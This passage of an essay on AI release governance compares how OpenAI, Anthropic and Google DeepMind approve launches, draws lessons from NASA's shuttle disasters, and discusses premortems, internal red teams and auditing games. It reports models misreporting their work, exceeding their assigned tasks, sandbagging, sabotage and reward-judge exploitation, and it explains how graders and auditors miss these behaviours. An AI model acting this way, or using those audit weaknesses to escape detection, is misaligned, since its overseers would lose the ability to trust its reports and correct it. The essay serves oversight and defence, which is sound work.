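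By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model had to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development or release. The advisory group "may" review the outcome, but it is unclear who decides when it does. The board committee oversees the process.

The Astra launch showed what can happen when no one is clearly responsible for enforcing a safety rule. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified safeguards for that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to revise the framework. Not For Private Gain objected in September that OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical and resumed its largest training run without first writing those safeguards into the framework. OpenAI had added many safeguards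 and slowed its work, but the framework didn't require anyone outside management to confirm that the safeguards were enough before work resumed.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives decisions about risk reports to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than to a committee. After staff experts draft a report and colleagues criticise it, the two decide whether it is adequate and what that means for developing and releasing models. The officer also has to approve relevant release decisions and settles questions about what the policy means. Sam McCandlish and his successor in the post, Jared Kaplan, are both Anthropic co-founders.

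Anthropic has no published rule for what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. If both must approve a release, as the policy's wording suggests, the officer can block it, and the chief executive could overrule him only by replacing him. If the chief executive's view prevails, the officer can only advise. Anthropic could settle this with one sentence in the next version of the policy.

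A second signature helps little unless the second person judges independently. Suppose a chief executive approves one unsafe model in five, and an officer working separately would do the same. If their errors are unrelated, they would jointly approve one unsafe model in 25 (0.2 × 0.2). If the officer instead follows the chief executive 80% of the time and judges independently otherwise, they would approve about one in six (0.2 × 0.84), hardly better than the chief executive alone. These numbers are invented, but two founders who have worked closely together for years may well share the same blind spots.

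Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision after it is made. They promptly receive the risk report and the internal criticism of it, which is a strength because directors often see only a polished conclusion. The Trust can elect a majority of the board, which gives it long-term influence over the company's leaders, and since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews. But the policy gives neither body a routine chance to stop a release in advance.

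The one exception is that Anthropic needs explicit approval from both the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a "major role" in its decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Requiring approval here is sensible because competition makes that argument especially tempting. The weak point is the word "major", because executives who wanted to avoid the vote could rest more of their case on something else.

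Risk reports also appear every three to six months, not with each launch. A significantly more capable model needs a published analysis when it comes out, but the approval procedure applies to the periodic reports. Between reports, the main formal check on a release is the officer's general duty to approve it.

At Google DeepMind, councils of senior staff make the decisions. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 named three that might have to approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google-wide compliance council. Under the framework, the company could release a model that had reached such a level only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate.

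Formally, this is more than advice, but Google DeepMind did not specify which council would decide in a given case, how its members would vote or whether an executive could overturn a refusal. In April 2025 the company wrote that Shane Legg, one of its founders, led the AGI Safety Council, while the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the head of responsibility, Helen King, chaired the other DeepMind council. All three are influential, but they are also senior members of the organisation whose models they approve. There is no public case of a council refusing a launch that other executives wanted.

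### The GPT-4 trial in India

OpenAI and Microsoft once ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had more formal power than today's Safety Advisory Group. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, OpenAI wrote that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability. Such a model therefore should not have been released unless the board had explicitly approved it.

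In 2022, Microsoft reportedly gave some Bing users in India access to GPT-4 before the safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, described the episode in court in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model did not present a huge risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

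OpenAI's directors apparently learned of the trial by chance. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey wrote in 2025 that an employee mentioned it to one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had raised it. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, gave video testimony about the board's wider difficulties. "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed," she said, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

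Someone went ahead without asking the safety board, so nobody had to argue with it or overrule it. Perhaps they thought of the trial as a small experiment and not as a deployment. A company can avoid this by defining a release as any use by people outside the company, however few, and by enforcing the rule in software. If the system that serves models to users won't load a new one without an approval code from the safety body, forgetting to ask delays the release, and skipping the check takes deliberate effort and leaves a record.

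### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, a day before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model had improved on what Jain called laziness, the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between reducing laziness and keeping the model within its limits, since a model that keeps going when a task is difficult may also go beyond what it is authorised to do.

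The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Rai (2026), summarising the report in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model sometimes misreported its own actions and that it went beyond its assigned task without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety tests.

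OpenAI held GPT-6.1 back because of how it behaved, even though customers would have wanted its persistence. OpenAI handled this better than the GPT-4o update of April 2025, when it gave users' approval more weight than testers' doubts.

The public record does not show who recommended shelving the model or who made the decision. Under OpenAI's framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or his designee, and Jain's role in explaining it suggests that the safety systems team supplied the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group may have advised against release, or the board's committee may have asked for a delay. Such a request cannot be one of the two formal requests Kolter testified about, because he testified months earlier. Everyone may also have agreed, without anyone using a formal power.

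OpenAI has also not published the pass mark, any dissent, or whether staff kept using the model. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but mentioned the "extremely high bar" only for models it ships to users.

OpenAI also gave up relatively little by shelving GPT-6.1. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had gone on sale only 25 days earlier. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, the company had added two more GPT-6 models the week before and said that others were coming soon. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Altman had also just endorsed a call for slower development, at a time of close outside scrutiny, so launching a more deceptive model that month could have hurt the company more than waiting.

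The decision still deserves credit, and announcing it on the eve of a developer conference was probably uncomfortable. But it shows only that OpenAI will stop a release when it has a good substitute on sale. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI held back a model when it had nothing else to offer and a rival was clearly ahead.

### How a no became a yes at NASA

NASA's two shuttle disasters show how people can reverse a formal refusal. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. The rubber seals in the boosters stiffened in the cold, and the forecast was for temperatures well below 53°F (12°C), the lowest at which the engineers had experience of a launch.

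A NASA manager said he was appalled that Thiokol, the contractor, recommended against launching Challenger, but that he would not launch against its advice. At that point, the engineers' objection was enough to stop the launch. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. During that time, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to recommend the launch over their engineers' protests. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

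The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging and "in order to accommodate a major customer". The officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching.

NASA pressured the company that had objected until it withdrew its objection, so NASA never had to overrule it. The forecast and the data on the seals did not change during the private discussion. A safety group in an AI company could face similar pressure the night before a launch, and a rule that only the board may overrule the group would not help if the group gave way. The group should therefore be allowed to withdraw an objection only if it records the new evidence that changed its mind, and the original objection should still go to whoever makes the final decision.

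A formal hold has little force if the manager responsible for the schedule can lift it. After earlier damage to the seals, NASA's booster project imposed a launch constraint in 1985, which should have stopped flights until engineers resolved the problem. The project's manager then waived the constraint for each flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

A piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers tried several times to obtain images of the damage, but managers did not pursue them, and seven more astronauts died when the shuttle broke up on its return in February 2003. The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent technical authority with the sole power to waive technical standards. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Programme managers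 could still decide when to fly, but they could no longer waive the standards themselves.

NASA later gave its chief engineer and its safety office stronger, separate roles. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recorded a "no-go" for the next flight of the shuttle Discovery because foam might come loose again. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway, reasoning that if the shuttle was damaged, the crew could wait at the International Space Station for rescue. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal because they objected more to the risk to the shuttle than to the risk to the crew.

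Discovery's safe return does not prove that Griffin was right, but he handled the disagreement far better than managers had in 1986. The objectors put their view on record and did not withdraw it. Griffin, who had final responsibility, knew about their objection, gave a reason that addressed it, and made the decision under his own name. The case is a good model for a written override. It also shows that the head of the organisation could still reverse a refusal, even after a reform meant to strengthen technical dissent.

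### A binding veto or one accountable executive

There are good reasons to leave the decision to one executive, who can weigh risks that a safety group may not see, including the risks of delay. If a new model stays within its limits more reliably than the one on sale, holding it back leaves customers with the worse model. Committee members who can block a launch but don't have to answer for the delay may refuse too readily. Several approving bodies may also rely on each other to catch problems, as the three lines of defence sometimes do, while a single decision-maker is clearly responsible for a bad decision.

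However, accountability works poorly for rare and severe harms. The executive benefits from a launch within days, while a serious failure may appear years later and hurt people with no connection to the company. Accountability also requires someone who can enforce it. If a chief executive can outlast the directors who dismiss him, as Altman did in 2023, his personal responsibility for a decision means little.

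A final veto avoids this problem, but blocking a major launch is so drastic that members may hesitate to do it unless they are certain, and alignment assessments seldom offer certainty. Members may get more use out of a milder power. This fits Kolter's testimony that his committee slowed releases far more often with questions than with formal requests.

For most releases, a hold is therefore the best compromise. If a model fails a release criterion, or the safety group recommends against release, the launch should stop automatically until a board committee decides. The chief executive can argue for lifting the hold, but the committee should hear separately from the safety group and have at least one technical adviser of its own. To prevent the filibuster that OpenAI worries about, the committee should have to decide within, say, ten working days. If it misses the deadline, the hold should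 remain in place and the full board should take over. Otherwise, an executive could get the model released by keeping the committee from meeting.

OpenAI already applies a similar default to alerts during training, where staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes.

Stopping a release should always be easier than starting one. The chief executive should be able to cancel any launch alone, and engineers should be able to withdraw a faulty model or return to the previous one without asking a committee. A block that no one can overrule makes sense for a few conditions that the company defines in advance, such as strong evidence that a model has tampered with its own assessment. In that case, the evidence a committee would use to lift the block is unreliable.

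The people who can place the hold also need protection. Someone other than the launch's sponsors should appoint them, for terms of perhaps three years, and nobody should be able to remove them during a review. Members should write down their views separately before they meet, because a chair who speaks first can easily turn a divided group into a unanimous one. Under OpenAI's current rules, the chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a single recommendation could hide a close split.

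A small developer may have too few directors for such a committee. It can still require any override to be in writing and send a copy to an outside director before the launch. This is weaker than a hold, but someone without a stake in the schedule will know about the objection in time to raise it with the chief executive.

### A decision record

Whatever powers a company chooses, it should write down each decision before the launch. The example below is for an imaginary model that had to pass the test described earlier, with no more than two failures in 630 runs:

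| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Release the final snapshot of Model K to all customers on 16 March |
| Evidence | The model took unauthorised actions in five of 630 runs. The observed rate is 0.8%, and the 95% upper limit is 1.7%. |
| Gaps | The team received 310 of the 400 hours of computing time it had planned for. It did not test the model with a web browser. |
| Recommendation | The safety group opposes release by five votes to two. All seven members' written views are attached. |
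| Dissent | Two members favour release because the observed rate is below 1% and the model now on sale does worse. One evaluator thinks that two of the failures would have damaged a customer's data. |
| Decision | On 10 March the chief executive asked the board committee to lift the hold. On 13 March it refused. |
| Reasons | The criterion concerns the upper limit, not the observed rate. The model now on sale does worse but cannot use a browser. A fix and a new test should take about three weeks. |
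| Conditions for a new decision | No more than two failures in 630 runs on unused tasks, including tasks with a browser |
| Distribution | The full board, the safety group, every evaluator who worked on the tests, and the company's outside assessors, all by 14 March. The next system card will include a summary. |

The entries on gaps and dissent are the most likely to disappear under commercial pressure, so dissenters should write their own entries and nobody else should edit them. Whoever overrides an objection should answer each point and sign the page before the launch, because explanations written afterwards tend to favor the person who made the decision.

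Distributing the record widely gives people who know the evidence a chance to correct it. An evaluator who counted five failures can object before the model is released if the record lists only two. Anthropic sets a good precedent by sharing its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, whereas OpenAI's employees have to ask for a summary. Details that could help an attacker or a competitor can go into an annex with fewer readers, but the votes, the dissent and the decision-maker's name should stay in the main text.

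## Running a premortem on an alignment assessment

A premortem is a short meeting in which a team assumes that its assessment was wrong and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method for projects of all kinds. In an alignment assessment, it is meant to bring out doubts that some evaluators would otherwise keep to themselves, either because the doubts seem too vague to write down or because no one wants to be the person who raises them in the last week before a release. The people who decide on the release can then take those doubts into account.

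### The procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes most of the steps below. In Klein's version, the project manager reviews the list of reasons after the meeting. Later versions added ranking the reasons.

1. **Announce the failure.** After briefing everyone on the plan, the leader says that it has failed spectacularly. For an alignment assessment, she might say, "It is six months after release, and the model has been doing something that our report said it would not do."
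2. **Write alone and in silence.** For a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally leave out as impolitic.
3. **Collect the reasons in turn.** Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the leader has recorded them all. The Uncertainty Project, a website on decision-making, advises against any objections or discussion at this stage.
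4. **Rank them.** The team first merges duplicates. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) has a useful rule for this: two failures belong together only if the same concrete fix would catch both, and "be more careful" is not a fix. Each person then privately estimates how likely each reason is to be true and how likely the planned tests are to miss it. Multiplying the two gives a rough order. A reason with a 20% chance of being true that the tests would miss 90% of the time scores 18%, well above a likelier one (50%) that they would miss only 10% of the time (5%).
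5. **Change the plan.** For each of the top reasons, the team alters a test, a criterion or a claim in its report, and names the person who will do it.

When participants score the reasons the assessment might have failed, a problem that only one of them understands will rank low, so each participant should be able to keep one reason on the list whatever its score.

The meeting need not take more than an hour or two, which a team can usually find even shortly before a launch.

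### Why doubts become easier to voice

In an ordinary review, an evaluator who thinks the assessment may be wrong has to contradict colleagues who consider it finished. She also has to show that there is a problem, and if she is wrong, she may have delayed a launch for nothing. In a premortem, the leader tells everyone to assume the assessment has failed, so the evaluator only has to suggest a cause. Her colleagues are doing the same, so her criticism doesn't make her look disloyal.

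The social pressure can even push people to speak up. McDermott (2023), who attended one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate, recalls feeling that she had to say something insightful to show she belonged in the room.

Klein describes a project to supply software to military planners. One team member said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, but in the premortem he pointed out that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster method but had been reluctant to mention it. This is an anecdote from the premortem's inventor, but it shows how people can keep quiet about a problem that some of them have noticed and others know how to solve.

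A premortem does not stop a manager from holding a remark against someone afterwards. The leader should therefore record the reasons without names.

### What the experiments measured

As Collins points out in *The premortem*, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. The extra reasons could be important, trivial or wrong. This study is the source of the common claim that premortems make teams 30% better at foreseeing problems. Klein describes it as showing a 30% gain in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", although it did not measure correctness.

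In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested how a premortem affects overconfidence. They asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, the premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan by about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

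Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, as teams facing a launch date often are, but the study did not establish how much confidence the plan deserved. Thinking of solutions was enough to reassure the students, so evaluators who run a premortem before a launch may also leave the meeting reassured by fixes that nobody has made.

Neither study tested real launch decisions, and the students had no product to ship. A 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues came a little closer by using 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, though their bonuses and promotions did not depend on the outcome. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, a scenario based on a real case. A panel judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than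 teams that brainstormed, and they were better at spotting the rare, serious problems that people had missed in the real case.

Some evidence also comes from real projects. EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. The site credited the technique with greatly improving its teams' ability to identify risks. This was a favourable review of a method the site had already singled out as good practice, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

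There is fairly good evidence that premortems produce more reasons for possible failure and reduce confidence, but little evidence on whether they lead to better decisions. This evidence is enough to justify an hour's meeting, provided the team treats the reasons as hypotheses to test, not as findings.

### A worked example

Suppose the leader announces that, six months after release, the company has discovered that its model was misreporting its work to users the whole time. The model claimed to have run checks it had skipped and finished jobs it had abandoned.

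OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. In the premortem, the team has to explain how its assessment could have missed such a fault.

One plausible reason for an assessment to fail is that the team had used the same tests to guide training. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this worry about Anthropic's Claude 4 models in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview discusses this kind of risk, calling it contamination or "Goodharting". OpenAI may face the problem too, because it reportedly hopes to train further models from the underlying GPT-6.1 (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Its evaluators will have to work out whether a later model has become more honest or has only learned to pass the honesty tests.

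Another possible explanation is that the automated grader relied on the model's final message without checking it against the files and logs, so it could not tell a confident false report from a true one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a similar mistake in its checklist of flaws: developers may cite a test as evidence that a model lacks an ability when whoever built the test had assumed the model lacked it.

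The team may also have dropped its longest tests, which took several hours each, because training finished late and the launch date did not move. Customers then gave the model jobs of that length and had no practical way to check the results. People tend not to raise this kind of reason in ordinary meetings. In another of Klein's examples, an executive blamed a project's imagined failure on a lack of time before a corporate review, although nobody had mentioned time limits during a 90-minute kickoff meeting.

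The team can turn each reason into a test with an owner and a release criterion:

| Why the assessment missed it | Test | Owner | Release criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests had guided training | Write 700 new tasks after training ends, and compare the model's report on each with the logs | An evaluator who took no part in training | No more than two false reports |
| The grader believed the model | Mix 200 deliberately falsified reports with genuine ones, and count how many the grader catches | An engineer who did not build the grader | The grader catches at least 180 |
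| The team dropped the longest jobs | Run 100 jobs of several hours each, some of them impossible, and have people check every report | The head of evaluation, who books the computing time in advance | No false reports. If the team cannot run all 100, the model launches without support for long jobs. |

The first two tests depend on each other. The earlier limit of two failures in 630 runs assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches nine in ten, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.9%, and the team needs 700 runs (630 ÷ 0.9) for the same assurance. If the grader catches only half, the team needs 1,260 runs.

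The limit for long jobs is looser because a hundred clean runs show only that the rate of false reports is probably below 3%. One false report in every 33 long jobs would be a poor record, but establishing a stricter limit might take more computing time than the company will allow. If so, the report should give the 3% figure separately, so that nobody assumes the 1% limit also covers long jobs.

### When to hold it

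A team should hold its first premortem before it sets the release criteria, when tests are still easy to change and nobody has results to defend. OpenAI's release tests for the April 2025 GPT-4o update did not include one for sycophancy. A premortem at this stage might have led someone to write one, though there is no way to know.

The second premortem should come after the results are in and before the safety group makes its recommendation. The evaluators can then draw on what happened during the assessment, such as an odd transcript, a test that kept crashing or a last-minute change to the model. They should not use this session to loosen criteria they have already fixed. If they find a new reason the assessment could fail, the team can run an extra test or list the reason as a gap in the decision record.

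A premortem is useful only if the team has time to act on it. A company could reserve three working days between the meeting and the recommendation, along with a tenth of the assessment's computing budget, to test the concerns raised. If the team can't test a serious reason the assessment might be wrong in that time, the safety group should hear about it before voting.

### What developers have made public

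No frontier developer is publicly known to have run a premortem on an alignment assessment. Companies publish little about their internal meetings, so some may do so privately.

OpenAI came close to the idea in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which promised "regular safety drills to stress-test against the pressures of our business", as quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*. The Preparedness team was to run the drills, and OpenAI divided that team's work among other teams in 2026. That autumn, a spokesperson said that OpenAI runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The article is mainly about how executives are preparing for the political reaction to an AI disaster, rather than how they look for mistakes in an assessment.

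Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes stress tests in which a red team tries to disprove an assumption in an alignment plan, and Anthropic has a team with a similar task.

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" on a major terrorist attack carried out with AI, as one of them explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) comes closer to an alignment assessment, proposing that a team write a premortem that traces bad outcomes back to the decisions most open to misjudgment, add any new insights to its safety case, and keep the document for later audit. However, the project group itself evaluates the premortem by consensus, which is a weakness because an outside reader would be more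 likely to notice what everyone in the group had overlooked.

### How premortems go wrong

The easiest mistake is to hold the meeting as a ritual, where everyone lists a few familiar risks, the leader thanks them, and the launch goes ahead as planned. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), a practitioner's guide, warns against using the exercise to "launder a decision already made". Klein co-wrote a paper on the misuse of premortems on Wall Street, according to Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*.

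People who take the exercise seriously can still choose comfortable reasons. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports on three experiments and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their overconfidence, but also made them more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to take action to improve their results. An alignment assessment team might similarly blame a rival's launch or the model's awareness of being tested. The leader can counter this by asking that at least half of each person's reasons concern the team's own decisions.

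Evaluators may be less candid with managers in the room. Klein has the project manager read first, which may reassure the others that candour is safe. That can work if the project manager is the head of evaluation and nobody expects her to defend the launch date. It is much riskier if she is responsible for the launch, because an evaluator is unlikely to read out "we cut the long tests to meet your date" in front of her. Product and research managers should still contribute, because they know things that evaluators don't, but they can send in their reasons in writing or hold a separate session.

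A premortem may work nearly as well when people do it alone as when they do it in groups. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, compared students working alone with students working in groups and found no significant difference in how much their confidence in a plan changed. The experiment had only 43 students, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

Premortems may fail most often because nobody acts on them. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams with 68 members in total, early in a year-long project. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent that. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs, which would have meant giving up part of the game. For an AI developer, the fix that people most want to avoid will often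 be a delay.

Someone outside the evaluation team should therefore keep the list and close each item in writing. An item can be closed because a test ruled it out, the team changed the plan, or a named executive accepted the risk. The safety group should receive the whole list, with the open items first. An assessor can ask for the lists from the last few releases and check whether any item led to a change in a test, a criterion or a launch date.

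## Internal red teams that attack the assessment

A premortem takes an hour or two and relies on evaluators to doubt their own work. An internal red team's job is to doubt that work. Most red teams at AI companies attack the model, for example by trying to trick it into helping with a weapon. A red team can also attack the argument that the model is safe, which can lead to a different verdict.

Suppose evaluators conclude that a model is unlikely to sabotage anything because they found no sabotage in 2,000 test transcripts. A red team could attack the model by looking for a situation in which it does commit sabotage, or attack the argument by asking who read the transcripts, whether the automated grader can recognise sabotage, and whether the 2,000 tasks resemble the work that customers will give the model. If the grader misses half of all sabotage, the argument is weak even if the model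 is well behaved. The list of reasons from a premortem is a good place to start looking for such weaknesses.

### What the team needs

The red team needs the raw data, because a summary can hide the most important evidence. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's automated auditor, an AI agent that probes other models for bad behaviour. The auditor examined three versions of Claude that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three models. Evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

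The team also needs the draft argument, divided into claims that it can try to refute. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report based its case about sabotage on four claims: that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, that the alignment assessment had found none, that the model could not have undermined that assessment, and that it had limited ability to reason out of sight or work alone on long tasks. A red team can attack the third claim without finding anything wrong with the model, by showing that a different model with bad goals would have passed the assessment.

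The red team has to finish its review before the release decision, since after a launch the review can improve only the next assessment. The people who decide should also read the objections in the red team's own words. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who worked on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Thomas wrote that his first drafts were "more blunt" about how far the company's safety process fell short of what superhuman AI would require, and that with more time he would have pushed for somewhat different wording. He thought the published card still conveyed the concern fairly well, and he did not allege that anyone had suppressed it. But ordinary editing can unintentionally soften an objection. As with dissent in a decision record, nobody else should edit the red team's text, though the team that wrote the risk report can print its answers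 beside it.

### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does this job. In 2025 it reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4. Sam Bowman, the report's lead author, described it in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, as an independent team within Anthropic that had all the same information and came in to check the facts. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the review. The team could read everything Anthropic had removed from the public version, and the company asked it to judge whether those redactions were appropriate. The team also wrote a separate report on the evidence that Opus 4 had not reached the company's threshold for autonomy, according to the pilot report (Anthropic, 2025).

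The reviewers agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. They doubted some of the argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues write that they largely agreed with the internal review and a parallel one by METR, though not with every concern, and that more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements. Anthropic published the report with both reviews attached instead of waiting for agreement, which was the right choice because it let readers see the dispute.

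The drafting and the two reviews led Anthropic to revise its account of how sabotage might happen. They also supported changes to training meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. These changes mattered because one of the report's three main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, yet Anthropic conceded in the same document that its training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in that reasoning. Anthropic credits the process as a whole, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the changes came from the internal team.

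The pilot is weaker evidence that an internal red team can affect a release, because the reviewers never had to object while a launch was waiting for them. Opus 4 had been on sale since May when the authors finished their main draft on 20 August 2025, and the report did not cover two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The authors finished the final version on 26 October, which gave them and the reviewers more than nine weeks after the main draft. This timing and scope were reasonable for a practice run that the company's policy did not yet require.

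The reviews continued in 2026. Anthropic gave the team the redacted parts of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which it planned to publish shortly after that model's launch, and did the same in April with its report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic also shared drafts of the team's reviews with METR, an outside organization, which received an unredacted draft of the pilot review (METR, 2025) and a draft of the Opus 4.6 review (METR, 2026). This is a useful precaution because an outsider who has read the draft can notice if the company later softens the criticism.

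Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the people who write each risk report to seek "comprehensive internal feedback" on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this feedback before they decide. However, the rules on risk reports do not name the Stress-Testing team, guarantee it any minimum time or require Anthropic to publish its objections. An assessor should ask for the last few reviews and the dates on which the decision-makers received them.

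Less is public about this kind of work at other developers. Beyond the stress tests of alignment plans mentioned earlier, Google DeepMind and OpenAI may have staff who attack finished assessments without having said much about it.

### Auditing games

METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and disagreed mainly about how likely its alignment assessment was to detect a misaligned model. Reviewers can test this with a blind auditing game, in which one team gives a model a hidden objective or fault and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know what was hidden, so they can score the auditors' findings.

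*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an influential game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from the automated judge used in training, including by exploiting the judge's supposed quirks, such as favoring recipes that included chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck, but the result is another reason to give reviewers raw data.

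The three saboteurs described above were also used in a game with two harmless models. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real assessments, had two hours to identify the saboteurs among the five. The automated auditor had produced about 2,100 transcripts. By reading some of those with the most worrying scores, Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the saboteurs were easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide and because they also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. But the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's commercial ones, which made the saboteurs stand out less.

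Auditors did much worse when the organisers tried to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run by researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI. The red team built five models. Two were sandbaggers, which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and three were harmless but could have odd habits that made them look suspicious. Three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagger and mistook all three harmless models for sandbaggers.

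The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, which can bring out abilities a model has been holding back. They got two of the five right, still slightly worse than chance. Training on a correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so the auditors could not rely on it to tell the two apart. The organisers had directly trained the sandbaggers to underperform, and a model that learns to do so by accident might be easier to catch.

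Most games involve only a few models. *AuditBench* (2026) is a public collection of 56, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty. *AuditBench* also compares tools for automated auditors. The best results came from tools that help an auditor question the model without looking at its internals. This may differ from the 2025 game, in which the team without inside access failed, because the auditors in that game were people, and AI agents may be less able to use what they find inside a model.

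### Measuring the detection rate

Few developers have published how often their assessments catch planted flaws. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave results from several exercises:

| Planted flaw | Who looked for it | Models caught |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden objective, in a Haiku 3.5 model that researchers had worked hard to make difficult to see through | Human investigators | 1 of 1 |
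| Odd behaviours, in versions of Sonnet 3.5 that had instructions to show them | The automated auditor alone | 7 of 10 |
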